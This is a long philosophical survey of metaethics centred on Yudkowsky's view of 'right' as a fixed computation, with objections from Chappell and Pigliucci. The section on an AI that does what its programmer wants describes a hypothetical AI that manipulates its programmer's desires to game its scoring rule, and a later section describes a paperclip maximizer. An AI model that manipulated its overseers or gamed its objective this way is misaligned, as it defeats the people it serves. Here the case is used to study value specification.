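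The problem would not arise if words with the same role always had the same reference, because Eklund's community would then be impossible. Wedgwood's and Williams's theories would both have this result for the roles they describe. Reference magnetism is less helpful, since the other community's usage might be too different for eligibility to overcome. Even if it did, eligibility might have nothing to do with how anyone should act. Clarke-Doane quotes Eklund's example of two communities that use "tasty" for different foods. One community's word refers to a more fundamental property, because the foods its members like all contain a certain chemical element, but nobody would conclude that these people have better taste.

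Clarke-Doane thinks no theory of reference could solve the problem. Even if everyone's "ought" referred to the same property, his well-informed visitor would still have to decide which of the two properties to act on, and an expert who knew what every word referred to could not tell her whether to kill the one. He thinks it doesn't help to add that a rational person who knows what she ought to do will intend to do it, because "rational" has a counterpart too, and anyone who is rational\* will intend to do what she ought\* to do.

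Some philosophers hope to find something in our concept of "ought" that gives it special authority. McPherson (2017), in *Authoritatively Normative Concepts*, explains the practical "ought" in terms of the norms that define an activity he calls non-arbitrary selection. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between "ought" and "ought\*" chooses arbitrarily. If she wants a non-arbitrary choice, she is already engaged in the activity, and its norms apply to her as the rules of chess apply to a chess player. A familiar objection is that she could instead take up a similar activity with different norms, non-arbitrary\* selection, just as someone accused of breaking the rules of chess could say she is playing another game. McPherson argues that his account can answer this objection. To satisfy Eklund, he would have to show that people who select non-arbitrarily\* are missing something that matters,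 without simply relying on our own sense of what matters.

Clarke-Doane argues that the only philosophers who avoid the problem are those who deny that moral judgements are factual and treat what one ought to do and what to do as the same question. On this view, a person settles the question when she forms an intention, because she cannot both kill the one and refrain. A realist might reply that knowing what one ought to do settles what to do by its nature. Clarke-Doane answers that if "settles" describes a fact, it has a counterpart too, and if it expresses a commitment, the realist has conceded the point.

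On an expressivist account, Eklund's other community means "ought" by its word and disagrees with us about what to do. But an expressivist in that community can end her deliberation in the same way as one in ours, with the opposite intention. Expressivism does not support the hope that the world itself favours one's own plans.

Clarke-Doane also doubts that we usually need to know moral facts to decide what to do. To decide whether to help a drowning child, we need to know that the child is drowning and that we can help, but not that helping would be good. Likewise, a person who sees a boy tormenting a cat can step in without finding out what "wrong" refers to.

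## Yudkowsky's account of "right" as a fixed question

People can usually decide what to do without knowing what "right" refers to, but anyone who wants to build a machine that does what is right has to give it a definite goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher, took up metaethics because of this problem. In a series of essays on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in the summer of 2008, he argued that "right" names one particular question, which human minds embody but which would stay the same if our minds changed.

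After reading one of Yudkowsky's essays, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested summarizing its view as "I should do X" means that I would attempt to do X if I were fully informed. This is close to dispositional theories of value, which equate what is valuable with what we would value under ideal conditions. Yudkowsky rejected the summary and wrote *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008) to explain why.

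### An AI that does what its programmer wants

Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who tries to build an AI that follows the principle "Do what I want", and partly succeeds. The AI scores each possible future by how much it contains of the thing the programmer wants and how strongly he wants it. Yudkowsky gives four of its scores.

| | 20 units of X exist | 30 units of Y exist |
|---|---|---|
| **The programmer weakly wants X** | +20 | 0 |
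| **The programmer strongly wants Y** | 0 | +60 |

At first the programmer weakly wants X, which is hard to obtain. Y is easy to make, and might be something as dull as iron atoms. The AI can score 20 at best if it leaves the programmer's desires alone, but 60 if it makes him strongly want iron atoms and then produces plenty of them. So it changes his desires and then turns the world into iron.

Yudkowsky considers several repairs and thinks they all fail. The programmer could tell the AI to ignore how strongly he wants things. The scores in the table fit a rule of one point per unit he weakly wants and two per unit he strongly wants, so without the bonus for strength the iron would score 30, which is still more than 20. Capping the score, say at 20, would fail if the AI had a 90 per cent chance of obtaining X and was almost certain of obtaining iron, because it would still do better on average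 by making him want iron. If he forbade the AI to change him at all, it couldn't talk to him, because talking to people changes them. If he forbade only certain ways of changing him, the AI would have a motive to look for others.

A reader of the essay proposed a simpler repair, which defines the programmer's values as what he wanted before anyone switched the AI on. This seems to remove the AI's motive for changing him. It works like rigidifying an analysis of "wrong", with the programmer's earlier desires in place of our actual attitudes. But the AI would also be bound by everything the programmer wanted at that time, including anything he wanted out of ignorance or would later have been ashamed of.

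The AI treats a future as good whenever people in it want something and have it. Yudkowsky argues that we don't judge futures that way, because if we did, we would gladly let someone alter us to want something easy to provide. Another reader replied that ascetics do train themselves to want less, and that many people would take a pill to make vegetable juice taste like a milkshake. But people who choose a simple life usually think it is healthier or freer than their old one, and they would not be equally happy to acquire a craving for iron.

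### Two calculators

Yudkowsky compares our way of judging and the AI's to two calculators. When someone presses "2", "+" and "3", the first is designed to calculate 2 + 3, while the second is designed to calculate what it will itself display in response to those keys.

If a fault in its circuits makes the first calculator display 6, its answer is wrong, because 2 + 3 is 5 whatever the calculator displays. The second calculator can't give a wrong answer, because the correct answer is whatever it displays, whether that is 6 or 400.

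Yudkowsky thinks we are like the first calculator. When we wonder what is right, we are asking something more like what will keep our friends from getting hurt. If we were trying to predict our own decision instead, whatever we decided would be correct.

Ord's summary turns a claim about what is right into a claim about the speaker's own behaviour. The speaker is not quite as infallible as the second calculator, since if she lacks information she can be wrong about what she would attempt if she had it. But in a world where a drug has made her love cruelty, she might be cruel however much she knew. If so, Ord's formula, applied to her as she is in that world, implies that she should be cruel. Ord thought the view he was summarising was false, and he pressed Yudkowsky about people whose preferences change.

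The comparison also explains why the programmer's task is difficult. Yudkowsky imagines that the first calculator wants to build an AI that will give the right answer. The calculator has been working on a question all its life, but it has no access to its own transistors and can't print the question out. So it wants the AI to examine its circuits, find the question that is there now, and answer it. Rewarding the AI for answering whatever the calculator asks would not achieve this, because the AI could rewire the calculator to ask something easier.

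Yudkowsky proposed an AI of roughly this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). According to a summary of his essay *Mirrors and Paintings*, a computer would look at human brains and deduce morality from them, because people are not clever enough to program morality by hand. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* he admits that he is still working out some of the problems this raises.

### What the question is

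Yudkowsky holds that "I should do X" means that X answers a question that begins "What will save my people? How can we all have more fun?" The question also covers how we can get more control over our lives, what the funniest jokes are, and around a thousand other things.

*The Meaning of Right* (2008) explains how a mind could come to embody such a question. Yudkowsky starts with a child tied to a railway track and a switch that would stop the train. Rightness passes backwards from an effect to its causes. If it is right to save the child, it is right to flip the switch. If a string flips the switch and a button pulls the string, it is also right to press the button.

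He then describes a simple planning machine that saves children. It works forwards from the actions it can perform and marks every situation it could bring about. It also works backwards from situations in which the child lives and marks everything that leads to them. Where the two sets of marks meet, the machine has a plan, which it carries out. The second mark works like our word "should", and in the machine it stands for *leading to the child's being alive*.

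Yudkowsky says that in human beings, "should" stands for a "much huger blob of a computation". It takes account of whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they are in control of their lives, whether justice was done, and much more. It also includes the arguments that would change our minds if we heard them, and our standards for what counts as a moral argument. People can therefore revise even their terminal values, the things they value for their own sake, and still be asking the same question.

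Nobody can write this computation out, because it is enormous and the people who use it can't list everything it contains. But they do know something about it. Yudkowsky used to think that he might be completely ignorant of morality, and that even the value of human happiness might be a self-serving delusion. He now thinks he should have asked why, in that case, he was so sure that morality did not consist in obeying Emperor Ming, the tyrant in the *Flash Gordon* stories. To reject that rule, he must have had some idea of what he was looking for.

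Yudkowsky thinks that when we say an act was right, we tell people something about the world, so rightness isn't only in our heads even if our brains attach the label "right" to things. He compares us to an imaginary people who automatically see the remainder that any group of objects leaves when divided by 5. To them, 17 pebbles look like 2 pebbles in this respect, and they have a word for the resemblance although they may not know how to count. They would be mistaken to think the pebbles carried an extra physical ingredient. But when one of them says that a heap has remainder 2, she says something true or false about the heap, and someone who can't see the remainder learns something from her.

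### The murder pill

Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways of understanding a word such as "sexy". We can treat it as a two-place function, which takes an admirer and a person to admire, and applies the admirer's tastes to that person. Or we can treat it as a one-place function, which has a particular set of tastes built in and needs only a person to apply them to.

Yudkowsky says that "right" is a one-place function. Suppose I imagine a world where somebody has secretly given me a pill that makes me want to kill people. A two-place function would take my tastes in that world as an input and return the result that killing is right. The output of the one-place function depends on whether anyone was killed, whether people are happy and whether they are in control of their lives, and not on my tastes, so killing people is as bad there as it is here. Yudkowsky says that if I did kill people after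 taking the pill, something other than morality would be controlling my actions.

The account therefore passes the change-of-values test. It also gives a natural answer to Socrates' question in the *Euthyphro*. Tormenting a cat is wrong because of what happens to the cat, which is the sort of thing the fixed question is about, and not because we disapprove of it. Simon Blackburn explains the wrongness of kicking dogs in the same way, but he takes the explanation to express an attitude, whereas Yudkowsky takes it to state a truth about what a certain computation yields.

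Yudkowsky thinks that we ask this question because evolution gave us brains that ask it, and that we might have asked a different one if evolution had gone differently. He does not infer that we should do whatever evolution programmed us to do, or even that we should trust our moral intuitions. His example is a man who says that interracial marriage disgusts him and that this is his moral intuition. Yudkowsky answers that no general rule requires us to obey our intuitions. The man can weigh his disgust against the better argument that such a marriage hurts nobody if both parties consent.

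### Bob, Sally and the possibility of error

The philosopher Richard Chappell objected to Yudkowsky's account with a case in which Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. Chappell argued that the account makes Bob's statement true if and only if Bob's own moral norms prohibit abortion. If they do, Sally has nothing left to dispute. But she and Bob plainly disagree, so Chappell concluded that Yudkowsky must be analysing something other than morality. Critics bring the same objection against speaker relativism.

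*Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) replies that there may well be a dispute about what Bob's norms prohibit. Chappell seems to picture Bob's morality as a list of opinions that Bob can read off. Yudkowsky thinks of it as a compact specification whose results may take a lot of work to derive. He gives the example of a Turing machine, an idealised computer, with only six internal states and two symbols. It writes more than 10¹⁴³⁹ ones on its tape before it halts, which nobody could guess from a glance at its description.

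Bob may therefore be wrong about his own morality in several ways. He may falsely believe that fetuses are aware of the outside world. He may have decided what counts as a person while confused about consciousness. He may have rejected his Christian upbringing as a bad influence without noticing that it still decides the outcome when he weighs considerations for and against abortion. Or he may take his opinion about abortion from the Bible because he thinks God's word determines what is right, although he would give up that way of deciding if he knew more about the universe.

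This explains how Bob can be mistaken, but not how Sally can disagree with him, since it would be odd if she were only correcting him about himself. Yudkowsky answers that each assumes the other is asking the same question. Sally thinks most human beings would come to agree with her if they knew the facts she knows and had heard the same arguments, and Bob thinks the same about himself. If their questions are the same, or similar enough to have the same answer about abortion, at least one of them is wrong.

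But Bob and Sally might be asking different questions. Perhaps, after correcting every mistake, Bob would still conclude that abortion is wrong and Sally that it is permissible. Yudkowsky accepts that they would then be wrong to think they were disagreeing, and would just be following different procedures. He criticises Chappell for taking it as certain that people disagree about morality, when we know at first only that they seem to. Some realists likewise accept that the visitor and the twin in Moral Twin Earth only appear to contradict each other.

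How much people's questions overlap is an empirical matter. Yudkowsky expects a good deal of overlap because we belong to one species and our minds work in much the same way. If three people find a pie, he says, it will occur to all of them to divide it into thirds. He also admits that two people who knew all the facts and argued for a million years might end up no closer. He offers no measurement of how similar people's questions are, though on his account that similarity determines whether Bob and Sally have a moral disagreement at all. They could not find out by introspection, since neither can inspect their own question in full.

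Yudkowsky recommends assuming that other people, even some psychopaths, share our question until we have good reason to think otherwise. If he learned that brain damage had left him unable to care about other people, and someone offered him a pill to repair it, he would take it. A psychopath who would make the same choice if he understood the facts is still asking our question, although he answers it badly. Other psychopaths might refuse the pill. Yudkowsky thinks it is very extreme to say that we have nothing to argue about with another human being.

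### Fairness, apples and logic

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012). The title comes from Terry Pratchett's novel *Hogfather*, in which Death tells his granddaughter Susan to grind the universe to powder and show him one atom of justice. Death concludes that justice is a lie people need to believe.

Yudkowsky thinks Susan should have replied by pointing to two heaps of apples on a table, one of 2 and one of 3. The product is 6. Nobody would find a 6 by grinding up the apples, the table or the universe, but it would be silly to call the 6 a lie. We get the 6 by applying a logical operation to a physical situation, and he thinks we judge acts right or wrong in the same way.

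Fairness is Yudkowsky's simplest case. Three people come upon a pie at the same moment in a place that belongs to nobody. Yancy thinks each should have a third. Zaire wants the whole pie. Xannon thinks it would be fair to give everyone's idea of fairness equal weight. Yudkowsky sides with Yancy, and says that in this case fairness just is division into equal parts. He replies to Xannon that defining "fair" as "what everyone thinks is fair" would be circular, and would tell us no more than saying that fzeem is whatever everyone thinks is fzeem. The definition seems to make sense only because we already have some idea of what fairness is.

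Zaire might complain that Yudkowsky has simply defined the word to suit himself. He answers that mathematicians are not being high-handed when they lay it down that two different numbers never have the same successor. They are making clear that they are talking about the counting numbers and not about something else. (He says in the same essay that he does not see this as a case of "rigid designation", although several philosophers had suggested it to him.)

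He also argues that rightness must be a matter of logic. Atheists often ask believers whether it would be good to slaughter babies if God commanded it. If changing God's mind could not make it good, morality does not come from God. Yudkowsky extends the argument to everything physical. If a stone tablet of morality stood somewhere in the universe, carving new words on it could not make it good to slaughter babies. Since no such physical change could alter what is right, he concludes that rightness is "a logical thingy rather than a physical thingy".

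Yudkowsky's argument proves less than he wants. Physical changes often do alter which acts are right. Flipping the switch is right because the train is coming, and might not be if the track were empty. So he must mean that no physical change could alter the standard by which we judge acts. But a philosopher who thinks that "good" works like "water" can agree, even though people discovered what water is through chemistry rather than logic. The stone tablet example counts against a theory that makes right and wrong depend on an inscription, but it doesn't settle whether the standard is a computation, a cluster of human goods or something else that could not have been otherwise.

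### The paperclip maximizer

Writers on AI often use the example of a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to increase the number of paperclips. It may be far better than we are at science and planning, and it would turn us into paperclips if it could. A dispositional theorist might wonder whether "right" would mean "produces paperclips" when the maximizer used the word.

Yudkowsky thinks the machine has no opinions about what is right. He compares this to mathematical elegance. When he sees an unexpectedly short proof, he has a pleasant sense that it is elegant. If someone rewired his brain so that he reacted similarly to proofs whose words contained many vowels, his feeling would now be about vowels. Those proofs would not become elegant, and he would not have acquired a strange new theory of elegance. He suspects the feeling itself would also be different.

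On Yudkowsky's account, a human who tries to do what is right has in mind such things as life, health, friendship, knowledge, freedom and the fair distribution of goods, which he takes from a longer list by the philosopher William Frankena. A paperclip maximizer computes something else, and instead of a justification it looks for what Yudkowsky calls "clippyflurph". We can say that it has no justification for making paperclips, and it can find that preserving human life has no clippyflurph, without contradicting each other. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* adds that a paperclip maximizer and a pencil maximizer would not disagree with each other either, though they might well fight.

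Yudkowsky says that it is better to do what is right than to make paperclips. In his view, "better" has a definite meaning, and by that meaning life is better than paperclips. If someone asks whether it is *really* better, "really" must mean something too, and he expects that spelling out its meaning will lead to the same answer.

The paperclip maximizer could go through the same steps with its own words and conclude in favour of paperclips. Matti Eklund's example of a community with a rival "ought" raised the same difficulty for realists, who seem to need a further question about which word to follow. Yudkowsky denies that there is such a question, because any standard we could use to compare life with paperclips would be one more ordering of outcomes, and someone could build a machine that followed a different ordering. In *The Meaning of Right* he also asks what use an external standard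 would be. If a great light in the sky announced that pain was better than happiness and told us to kill babies, we would still have to decide whether to obey, and he thinks we would have no moral reason to.

### Extrapolated volition

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a page from an online reference work on mathematics and AI, restates the account more carefully. To extrapolate someone's volition is to work out what she would want if her mind were better in certain respects. Suppose a friend asks you to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator, but you find only lemonade. If you bring her the lemonade because you think she would ask for it if she knew what was there, you have extrapolated her volition by adding one fact to her knowledge.

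In Yudkowsky's version there are three main directions of extrapolation:

- A person could know more facts, as in the case of the lemonade.
- She could consider more arguments. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to societies.
- She could understand herself better and have more self-control. Someone who campaigns against green shoes, and believes he does it out of kindness, might stop if he saw how much of his motive was bitterness towards the people who wear them.

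The page identifies "right", for each person at each moment, with the result of running this process on that person's mind as it actually is. Arbital says that the extrapolation should count only the kinds of argument she would endorse as valid. If a rotating pattern of spirals changed her mind by interfering with her brain, that change would not count.

Arbital says I use "right" to mean the result of the process for my actual mind. If I imagine taking a pill that makes me want to kill people, I should not run the process again on the mind I would then have. This also gives me a reason to refuse the pill, because my later self would murder children and it would still be wrong.

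Arbital supports the account by comparing it with counting. There can be six apples on a table although none of them carries a tag marked "6". People can miscount them. There would be six even if nobody had ever looked, and a pill that made you think there were seven would not add another. If our history had been different, our brains might have computed something other than the number of apples, but that wouldn't have changed how many there were. Even someone deeply confused about arithmetic could be confident that the number of apples was not a paperclip. Arbital holds that all of this is true of rightness too, and that a property computed in a similar but far more complicated way fits our ordinary beliefs about morality better than an irreducible quality attached to acts.

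The Arbital page rejects such a quality partly because it should not be possible to make murder good by switching a tag. Followers of Moore would deny that their view allows this. Most of them think two acts alike in every natural respect must also be alike in goodness, so nobody could change an act's goodness without changing its natural features. Arbital's other objections are more serious for them. It is hard to see how our brains could detect such a quality, or why we would have evolved to care about it.

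Moore's open-question argument would imply that goodness and our extrapolated volition are different, because we can sensibly ask whether our extrapolated volition is good. Arbital replies that the two can be identical even if it takes a lot of thought to see it. *The Meaning of Right* goes further and says that if we could write out both "right" and the big computation in full, we would have written the same thing twice. It says the question of whether they are the same never feels settled because we can't read our own minds that well.

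Arbital does not defend the common belief that a valid moral argument ought to persuade anyone who isn't making a mistake. No moral argument would persuade the paperclip maximizer. Arbital does not attribute this to bad reasoning, and it holds that the machine's indifference is no evidence about what is right. Michael Smith would question the first of these claims, since he counts indifference to other people's pain as a failure of reason. Arbital considers this objection and calls it a word game, because nobody could point to the place in the machine's program where it dropped a compelling argument. That reply shows that the machine works as designed, but Smith could say that a thing can work exactly as designed and still be unreasonable, although calling the machine unreasonable would not change what it does.

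The comparison with counting is weakest where Arbital uses it to explain how we could learn what is right. Suppose a superintelligent machine told you how many grains of sand you would think there were on a beach if you knew everything it knew and could think very fast. You would learn how many grains there were, although your brain does not affect the number. Similarly, if a trustworthy AI told you that after enough thought you would not want to eat cows, you would learn something about whether it is right to eat them. But we can say what counting is without mentioning your brain, so it makes sense to suppose that you might still miscount the sand however much you knew. We have no such independent description of rightness. If extrapolating my actual mind, using only arguments I endorse as valid, led to approval of cruelty, then cruelty would be right in my sense of the word, and I could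 not coherently fear that the process had led me astray. Andy Egan found the same gap in Blackburn's account of moral error.

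## Whether Yudkowsky's account is rigid designation

Yudkowsky says that a pill that made him want to kill people would not make killing right. This sounds like the claim that "right" is a rigid designator, and several philosophers told him so, but he declined the label. If he declined it only because he misunderstood the term, the usual worries about rigidifying an analysis of "wrong" may apply to his account too.

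### Why he declined the label

In *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky discusses rigid designation in connection with the word "fair". He takes the philosophers to be suggesting that the word intrinsically refers to something to do with equal division, and he doesn't think words have such a power. Someone who hears the sound "num-berz" and thinks of Euclidean geometry has attached the sound to a different subject, without making any mistake about numbers. He calls words "window dressing on the underlying entities" and says he cares about fairness itself, which he regards as a logical entity, and not about the word.

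Yudkowsky also objects to talk of designation more generally, because he believes that the world contains only what physics and logic describe, and designation doesn't seem to belong to either. He isn't very interested in discussing it until someone explains it in more basic terms.

A reader who posts as tristanhaze, a philosopher working in Melbourne, replied that philosophers of language mean something else by "rigid designation". An expression can be rigid only as people use it in a particular language, not merely as a string of sounds. As we use them, "the first person to climb Everest" picks out different people in different possible worlds, while "George Washington" always picks out the same man. "Is fair" also seems rigid, because we use it to attribute the same property whatever situation we are describing. "Possesses my favourite property" does not, since I might have had a different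 favourite.

Kripke had guarded against the same misreading by saying that he meant names as we use them, whatever other people might use the same sounds for. Yudkowsky makes the same point with his example of "num-berz".

Yudkowsky replied to the correction that he would like to say "sure" and delete the paragraph. He hesitated because other readers would then tell him that his essay was just a rigid-designation theory of morality, as several people already had, and he asked for suggestions. Pigliucci (2013) complained in a footnote to *LessWrong on morality and logic* that Yudkowsky seemed to have missed the distinction between logic and the philosophy of language.

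### What he holds under another name

On Yudkowsky's account, "right" is rigid in Kripke's sense. When we describe the world in which he has taken the pill, our word still stands for what it stands for here. One reader explained that if aliens altered human beings to want completely different things, "should" would still stand for what it does now, just as "2" would still stand for 2 if everyone had three eyes. The description "the number of eyes a human being has" would pick out 3 instead.

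The comparison with numbers also shows how Yudkowsky's account differs from a rigidified analysis. A philosopher has to add the word "actually" to make "what we disapprove of" rigid. "The sum of two and two", which tristanhaze also gives as an example of a rigid expression, is rigid without that word because the sum is the same in every world. If rightness is a logical function, an expression that spelled out the whole function would be rigid in the same way.

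Nobody can spell out the question that "right" refers to on Yudkowsky's account, so he identifies it indirectly, as the question that human minds embody. This description picks out other questions in worlds where evolution went differently. If the description gave the meaning of "right", killing might be right in some of those worlds. So it can only fix the word's reference, as "the length of the stick in Paris" does for "metre".

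Even if "right" is a rigid designator, it could name a property that depends on people's attitudes, and then the pill could still change what is right. Yudkowsky also needs to claim that the fixed question "right" refers to is about what happens to the victims, not whether the killers approve. He therefore has some reason to feel that the label "rigid designator" misses his main point, which is about what "right" refers to rather than how it refers.

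Yudkowsky argued against the idea that sounds have a built-in reference, which is not part of Kripke's theory, so it is misleading to say that he argued against rigid designation. In his 2008 essay *No License To Be Human*, he argues against the view that altering human values tomorrow would change what we mean by "morality" today. In rejecting that view, he treats "morality" as rigid. According to one of his readers, he wrote at least some of his early essays on the subject before he had heard of rigid designators.

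### Chappell's reading

In 2011, Richard Chappell restated Yudkowsky's account in the vocabulary that Yudkowsky later declined. He separated two claims:

- "Right" means, roughly, "promotes X, Y and Z", where X, Y and Z are goods outside the speaker's mind.
- "Right" has this meaning because the speaker desires X, Y and Z, or would desire them after some suitable idealisation.

The first claim belongs to semantics and the second to metasemantics. Chappell thinks people misunderstand Yudkowsky when they read the second claim into the first, as if calling an act right meant talking about one's own desires. Another defender of Yudkowsky makes the same point about water. English speakers determine what "water" means by how they use the word, but a sentence about water is not about English speakers.

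Chappell then imagines a version of himself, KillerRichard, who has the fundamental values of a serial killer. KillerRichard's language differs slightly from ours, so he speaks truly when he says "Murder is right!" We also speak truly when we say in our own language that murder is wrong in his world, so KillerRichard and Chappell only seem to contradict each other.

Chappell saw some advantages in this theory. It gives nobody a reason to replace people's desires with ones that are easier to satisfy, as the AI in Yudkowsky's example did when it made its programmer want iron atoms. It fits ordinary moral talk better than simple subjectivism does, and it doesn't require any mysterious properties. But he didn't accept it. He thought people who want to avoid mysterious properties would do better to adopt an error theory, according to which people who make moral statements are attributing objective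 moral properties to acts, but nothing has such properties.

Yudkowsky responded to this reading in the discussion of his 2012 essay. He asked whether Chappell was claiming, apart from any point about language, that murder would still be wrong in a world where he desired to murder. If so, Yudkowsky said, he would change his paragraph to say that he wasn't trying to talk about language use or about human brains and desires. Chappell explained that on his reading our desires determine which things our moral concepts pick out, but those things are love, friendship and so on. Yudkowsky said this "does sound good to me", but wondered whether one could say it without talking about reference, which must consist in something more basic.

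Yudkowsky was uneasy about explaining how our moral concepts "came to pick out" certain properties. To him, this sounded like explaining how the successor relation came to pick out the natural numbers. He preferred to ask how moral concepts came to have the power to move us and, in the case of numbers, how our brains came to reflect them.

Why kindness moves us is a different question from why "right" stands for something that includes kindness and leaves out glory. Many things move us, including glory and revenge, so answering the first question doesn't answer the second. Nobody had to arrange for 7 to follow 6, but the word "seven" still had to acquire its meaning, and so did "right". Yudkowsky's remarks show that he accepted the substance of Chappell's reading, but his preferred question leaves out part of what that reading was meant to explain.

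### What the computation adds

A reader of Chappell's summary complained that it left out the central part of Yudkowsky's theory. According to this reader, "right" stands for a computation that eventually yields something like "promotes X, Y and Z", rather than meaning "promotes X, Y and Z" itself. Yudkowsky had described morality as a project of "renormalizing intuition", which means working our intuitions into a consistent view. These include intuitions about which acts are right, what to do when intuitions conflict, and how to turn them into general principles.

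The possible-worlds definition of rigidity doesn't capture this difference. "97 × 89" and "8,633" pick out the same number in every world, so logicians assign them the same function from worlds to numbers. Yet a person can understand both expressions without realising that they pick out the same number. Similarly, if the moral computation necessarily favours whatever promotes X, Y and Z, then "favoured by the computation" and "promotes X, Y and Z" are true of the same acts in every world. The reader wondered whether Chappell had overlooked the computation for this reason. Including the computation allows for another kind of error, in which somebody understands "right" and knows every relevant fact about abortion but still gets the answer wrong, as she might get a long multiplication wrong.

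Chappell replied that this was an improvement in degree, not in kind. In his view, the computation allows only for superficial mistakes and disagreements, like those between people who want the same thing but disagree about how to get it. To test this, he considers people who are logically omniscient, meaning they know the result of every computation. If they also know all the ordinary facts, including those about their own minds, then on Yudkowsky's account they could not be mistaken about what is right in their own sense of the word, or have conflicting beliefs about it. Chappell thinks such mistakes and conflicts should be possible.

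### Disagreement without ignorance

Chappell's first objection is that people can disagree about morality at the most fundamental level. In his example, Bob thinks abortion is wrong, Jane thinks it isn't, and nothing either could learn would change their minds. Chappell thinks they still disagree about abortion, while on Yudkowsky's account, as on speaker relativism, they are only talking past each other.

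One reader replied, much as Yudkowsky had in 2008, that people who seem to disagree fundamentally may still be trying to answer the same question, which one of them has answered badly. This explains why arguing with other people about morality is usually worthwhile, but it doesn't answer Chappell, because he has removed all uncertainty from the example.

A critic objected that Chappell's example assumes that omniscient people could still disagree about morality, which is the point in dispute. It is easy to imagine two intelligent people, Bob and Jane, who disagree about abortion, but Chappell also makes them omniscient. If moral truths are all logical truths, logically omniscient people know every one of them, so Bob and Jane have no conflicting beliefs, although they may still oppose each other's plans. They could have conflicting beliefs only if there were moral truths that logic and ordinary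 facts don't settle. So the example cannot refute Yudkowsky by itself.

Chappell relies on a claim about our concept of morality. He thinks that when we make a moral judgement, we are trying to conform to a standard outside ourselves, and that somebody with completely different values could be trying to conform to the same standard. He doesn't claim that every intelligent creature would eventually agree with us. On his view, a creature that wants to eat babies may be unreasonable to want this even if no argument would ever change its mind. If there is no standard outside ourselves, he thinks we should conclude that there are no moral facts. He compares saying instead that morality exists "as a computation" to learning that your mother left the coin under your pillow and concluding that the tooth fairy exists "as one's mother".

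The critic replied that words often survive the discovery that people were wrong about what they stood for. We say that people "write" when they press keys, and we might still call a vehicle a car if it had no wheels and flew. Moral words may survive in the same way. Many people who once thought that morality consisted of God's commands have lost their faith and still call cruelty wrong. But they also still think that people who sincerely approve of cruelty are mistaken. On Yudkowsky's account, they can say this only about people who share their question, which changes the use of "wrong" more than typing changed the use of "write".

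### Certainty about one's own values

The second objection is that each of us could know too easily that our values are right. If my fundamental values fix the reference of "right", I can know that they are right without any investigation, just as the person who defines "metre" by a stick can know that the stick is one metre long. Chappell finds it implausible that anyone could be infallible about this.

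Yudkowsky's defenders answer that nobody knows their own values well enough to be infallible. We deceive ourselves, and our values become more complicated the more we think about them. One defender contrasts us with an AI that has one simple goal and can read its own program. The AI could be quite certain what was "right" in its own sense, but we can never be sure that a particular value will survive reflection.

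Chappell points out that this confuses knowing that promoting X, Y and Z is right with knowing that my fundamental values are right, whatever they turn out to be. If I'm unsure what my values are, I can't be sure of the first, but I can still be sure of the second. Similarly, someone who has never seen the stick in Paris can know that it is one metre long without knowing how long a metre is.

Suppose Rosa is logically omniscient, so she knows everything her values imply, and she also knows everything about her own mind. She finds that her values favour cruelty. If ours don't, we can truly say that her cruelty would be wrong. But Rosa knows that cruelty is "right" as she uses the word, so she can't coherently wonder whether she has the wrong values. On Yudkowsky's account, we can't coherently wonder this about our own values either, though our ignorance makes that hard to notice. We can fear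 only that we have misread them or reasoned badly from them.

The participant who had raised the point about the computation found this troubling. They could ask, and did, whether extrapolating humanity's values would give the right answer, and they thought that fixing the problem would require retreating quite a bit from Yudkowsky's position. The participant believed that some other people meant the same thing by "morality" as they did but really disagreed with them about its nature, and that extrapolation was probably a good way to learn more. On this view, the result of the extrapolation would be evidence about what is right, but it would not be what "right" stands for.

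Another participant defended the comparison with mathematics. No ordinary list of axioms fully specifies the natural numbers, and every such list leaves some statements about them undecided. Mathematicians still believe they have a definite structure in mind and look for better theories of it, so perhaps we can do the same with morality.

The comparison with arithmetic is weaker than it looks, as a reply in the same discussion explained. Almost everyone accepts the same basic axioms for arithmetic, and we can derive much of what we want to know about numbers from them. We have no comparable axioms for weighing one person's pain against a slight annoyance to many others. Perhaps nothing in our minds settles such questions. "Right" might then be indeterminate between several logical functions and would not rigidly designate any of them.

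### Whether preferences can fix the reference

Chappell's third objection would apply even if people's values never differed. He thinks an adequately objective theory should not let our preferences fix the reference of "right" at all. In his view, moving preferences out of the word's meaning and into the explanation of why it has that meaning only shifts "the lump under the rug", because they still fix the word's reference.

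One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that an account as objective as Chappell wants is impossible, because the minds of complicated creatures like us are the only places in the universe that contain information about morality, and many other possible minds contain none. Chappell answered that, if so, this gives us no reason to prefer Yudkowsky's theory to an error theory.

In another discussion, Yudkowsky responds by distinguishing what causes our actions from what justifies them. Part of what causes us to save a baby is that certain considerations compel human beings, but this fact about human beings is no part of what makes saving the baby right. He accepts that how we came to refer to rightness has a causal explanation, but says he never uses that explanation as a moral justification.

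Pigliucci agrees with Yudkowsky about how to divide the pie, and agrees that no change to the physical universe could make it right to slaughter babies. But he denies that morality is, in Yudkowsky's phrase, logic "all the way down". Logic needs axioms, and he thinks the axioms of ethics come from the biology of social animals like us. In his view, Yudkowsky assumes that life and consciousness are better than paperclips, which neither logic nor physics can show.

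A reader of Pigliucci's blog suggested that Pigliucci and Yudkowsky disagreed less than Pigliucci thought, because Yudkowsky could say that biology explains why we care about this logical entity and not about one that favours paperclips. Pigliucci doubted that Yudkowsky could say this consistently, but he can if biology only fixes the reference of moral terms. Facts about our eyes and hands might explain why people took up Euclid's geometry before any other, but no proof about triangles uses those facts as premises. Yudkowsky similarly treats the axioms of morality as pointers to the subject we are discussing.

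This answers Pigliucci better than it answers Chappell. We don't object if people on another planet study a different geometry, but if they torture children, we want to say that they have reason not to, and we care whether this claim rests on anything besides the history of our own species. David Lewis was similarly uncomfortable with how closely his dispositional theory tied values to what we happen to be like.

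### The charge of relativism

Some readers thought Yudkowsky was a relativist who refused to admit it. One of them granted that "right", as Yudkowsky uses it, is a rigid designator, and that changing human beings would not change what is right. But this reader asked what was so special about the computation Yudkowsky calls "right", since it is only one very specific computation among countless others, and suspected that Yudkowsky had looked at human brains, liked what he found and decided to preserve it.

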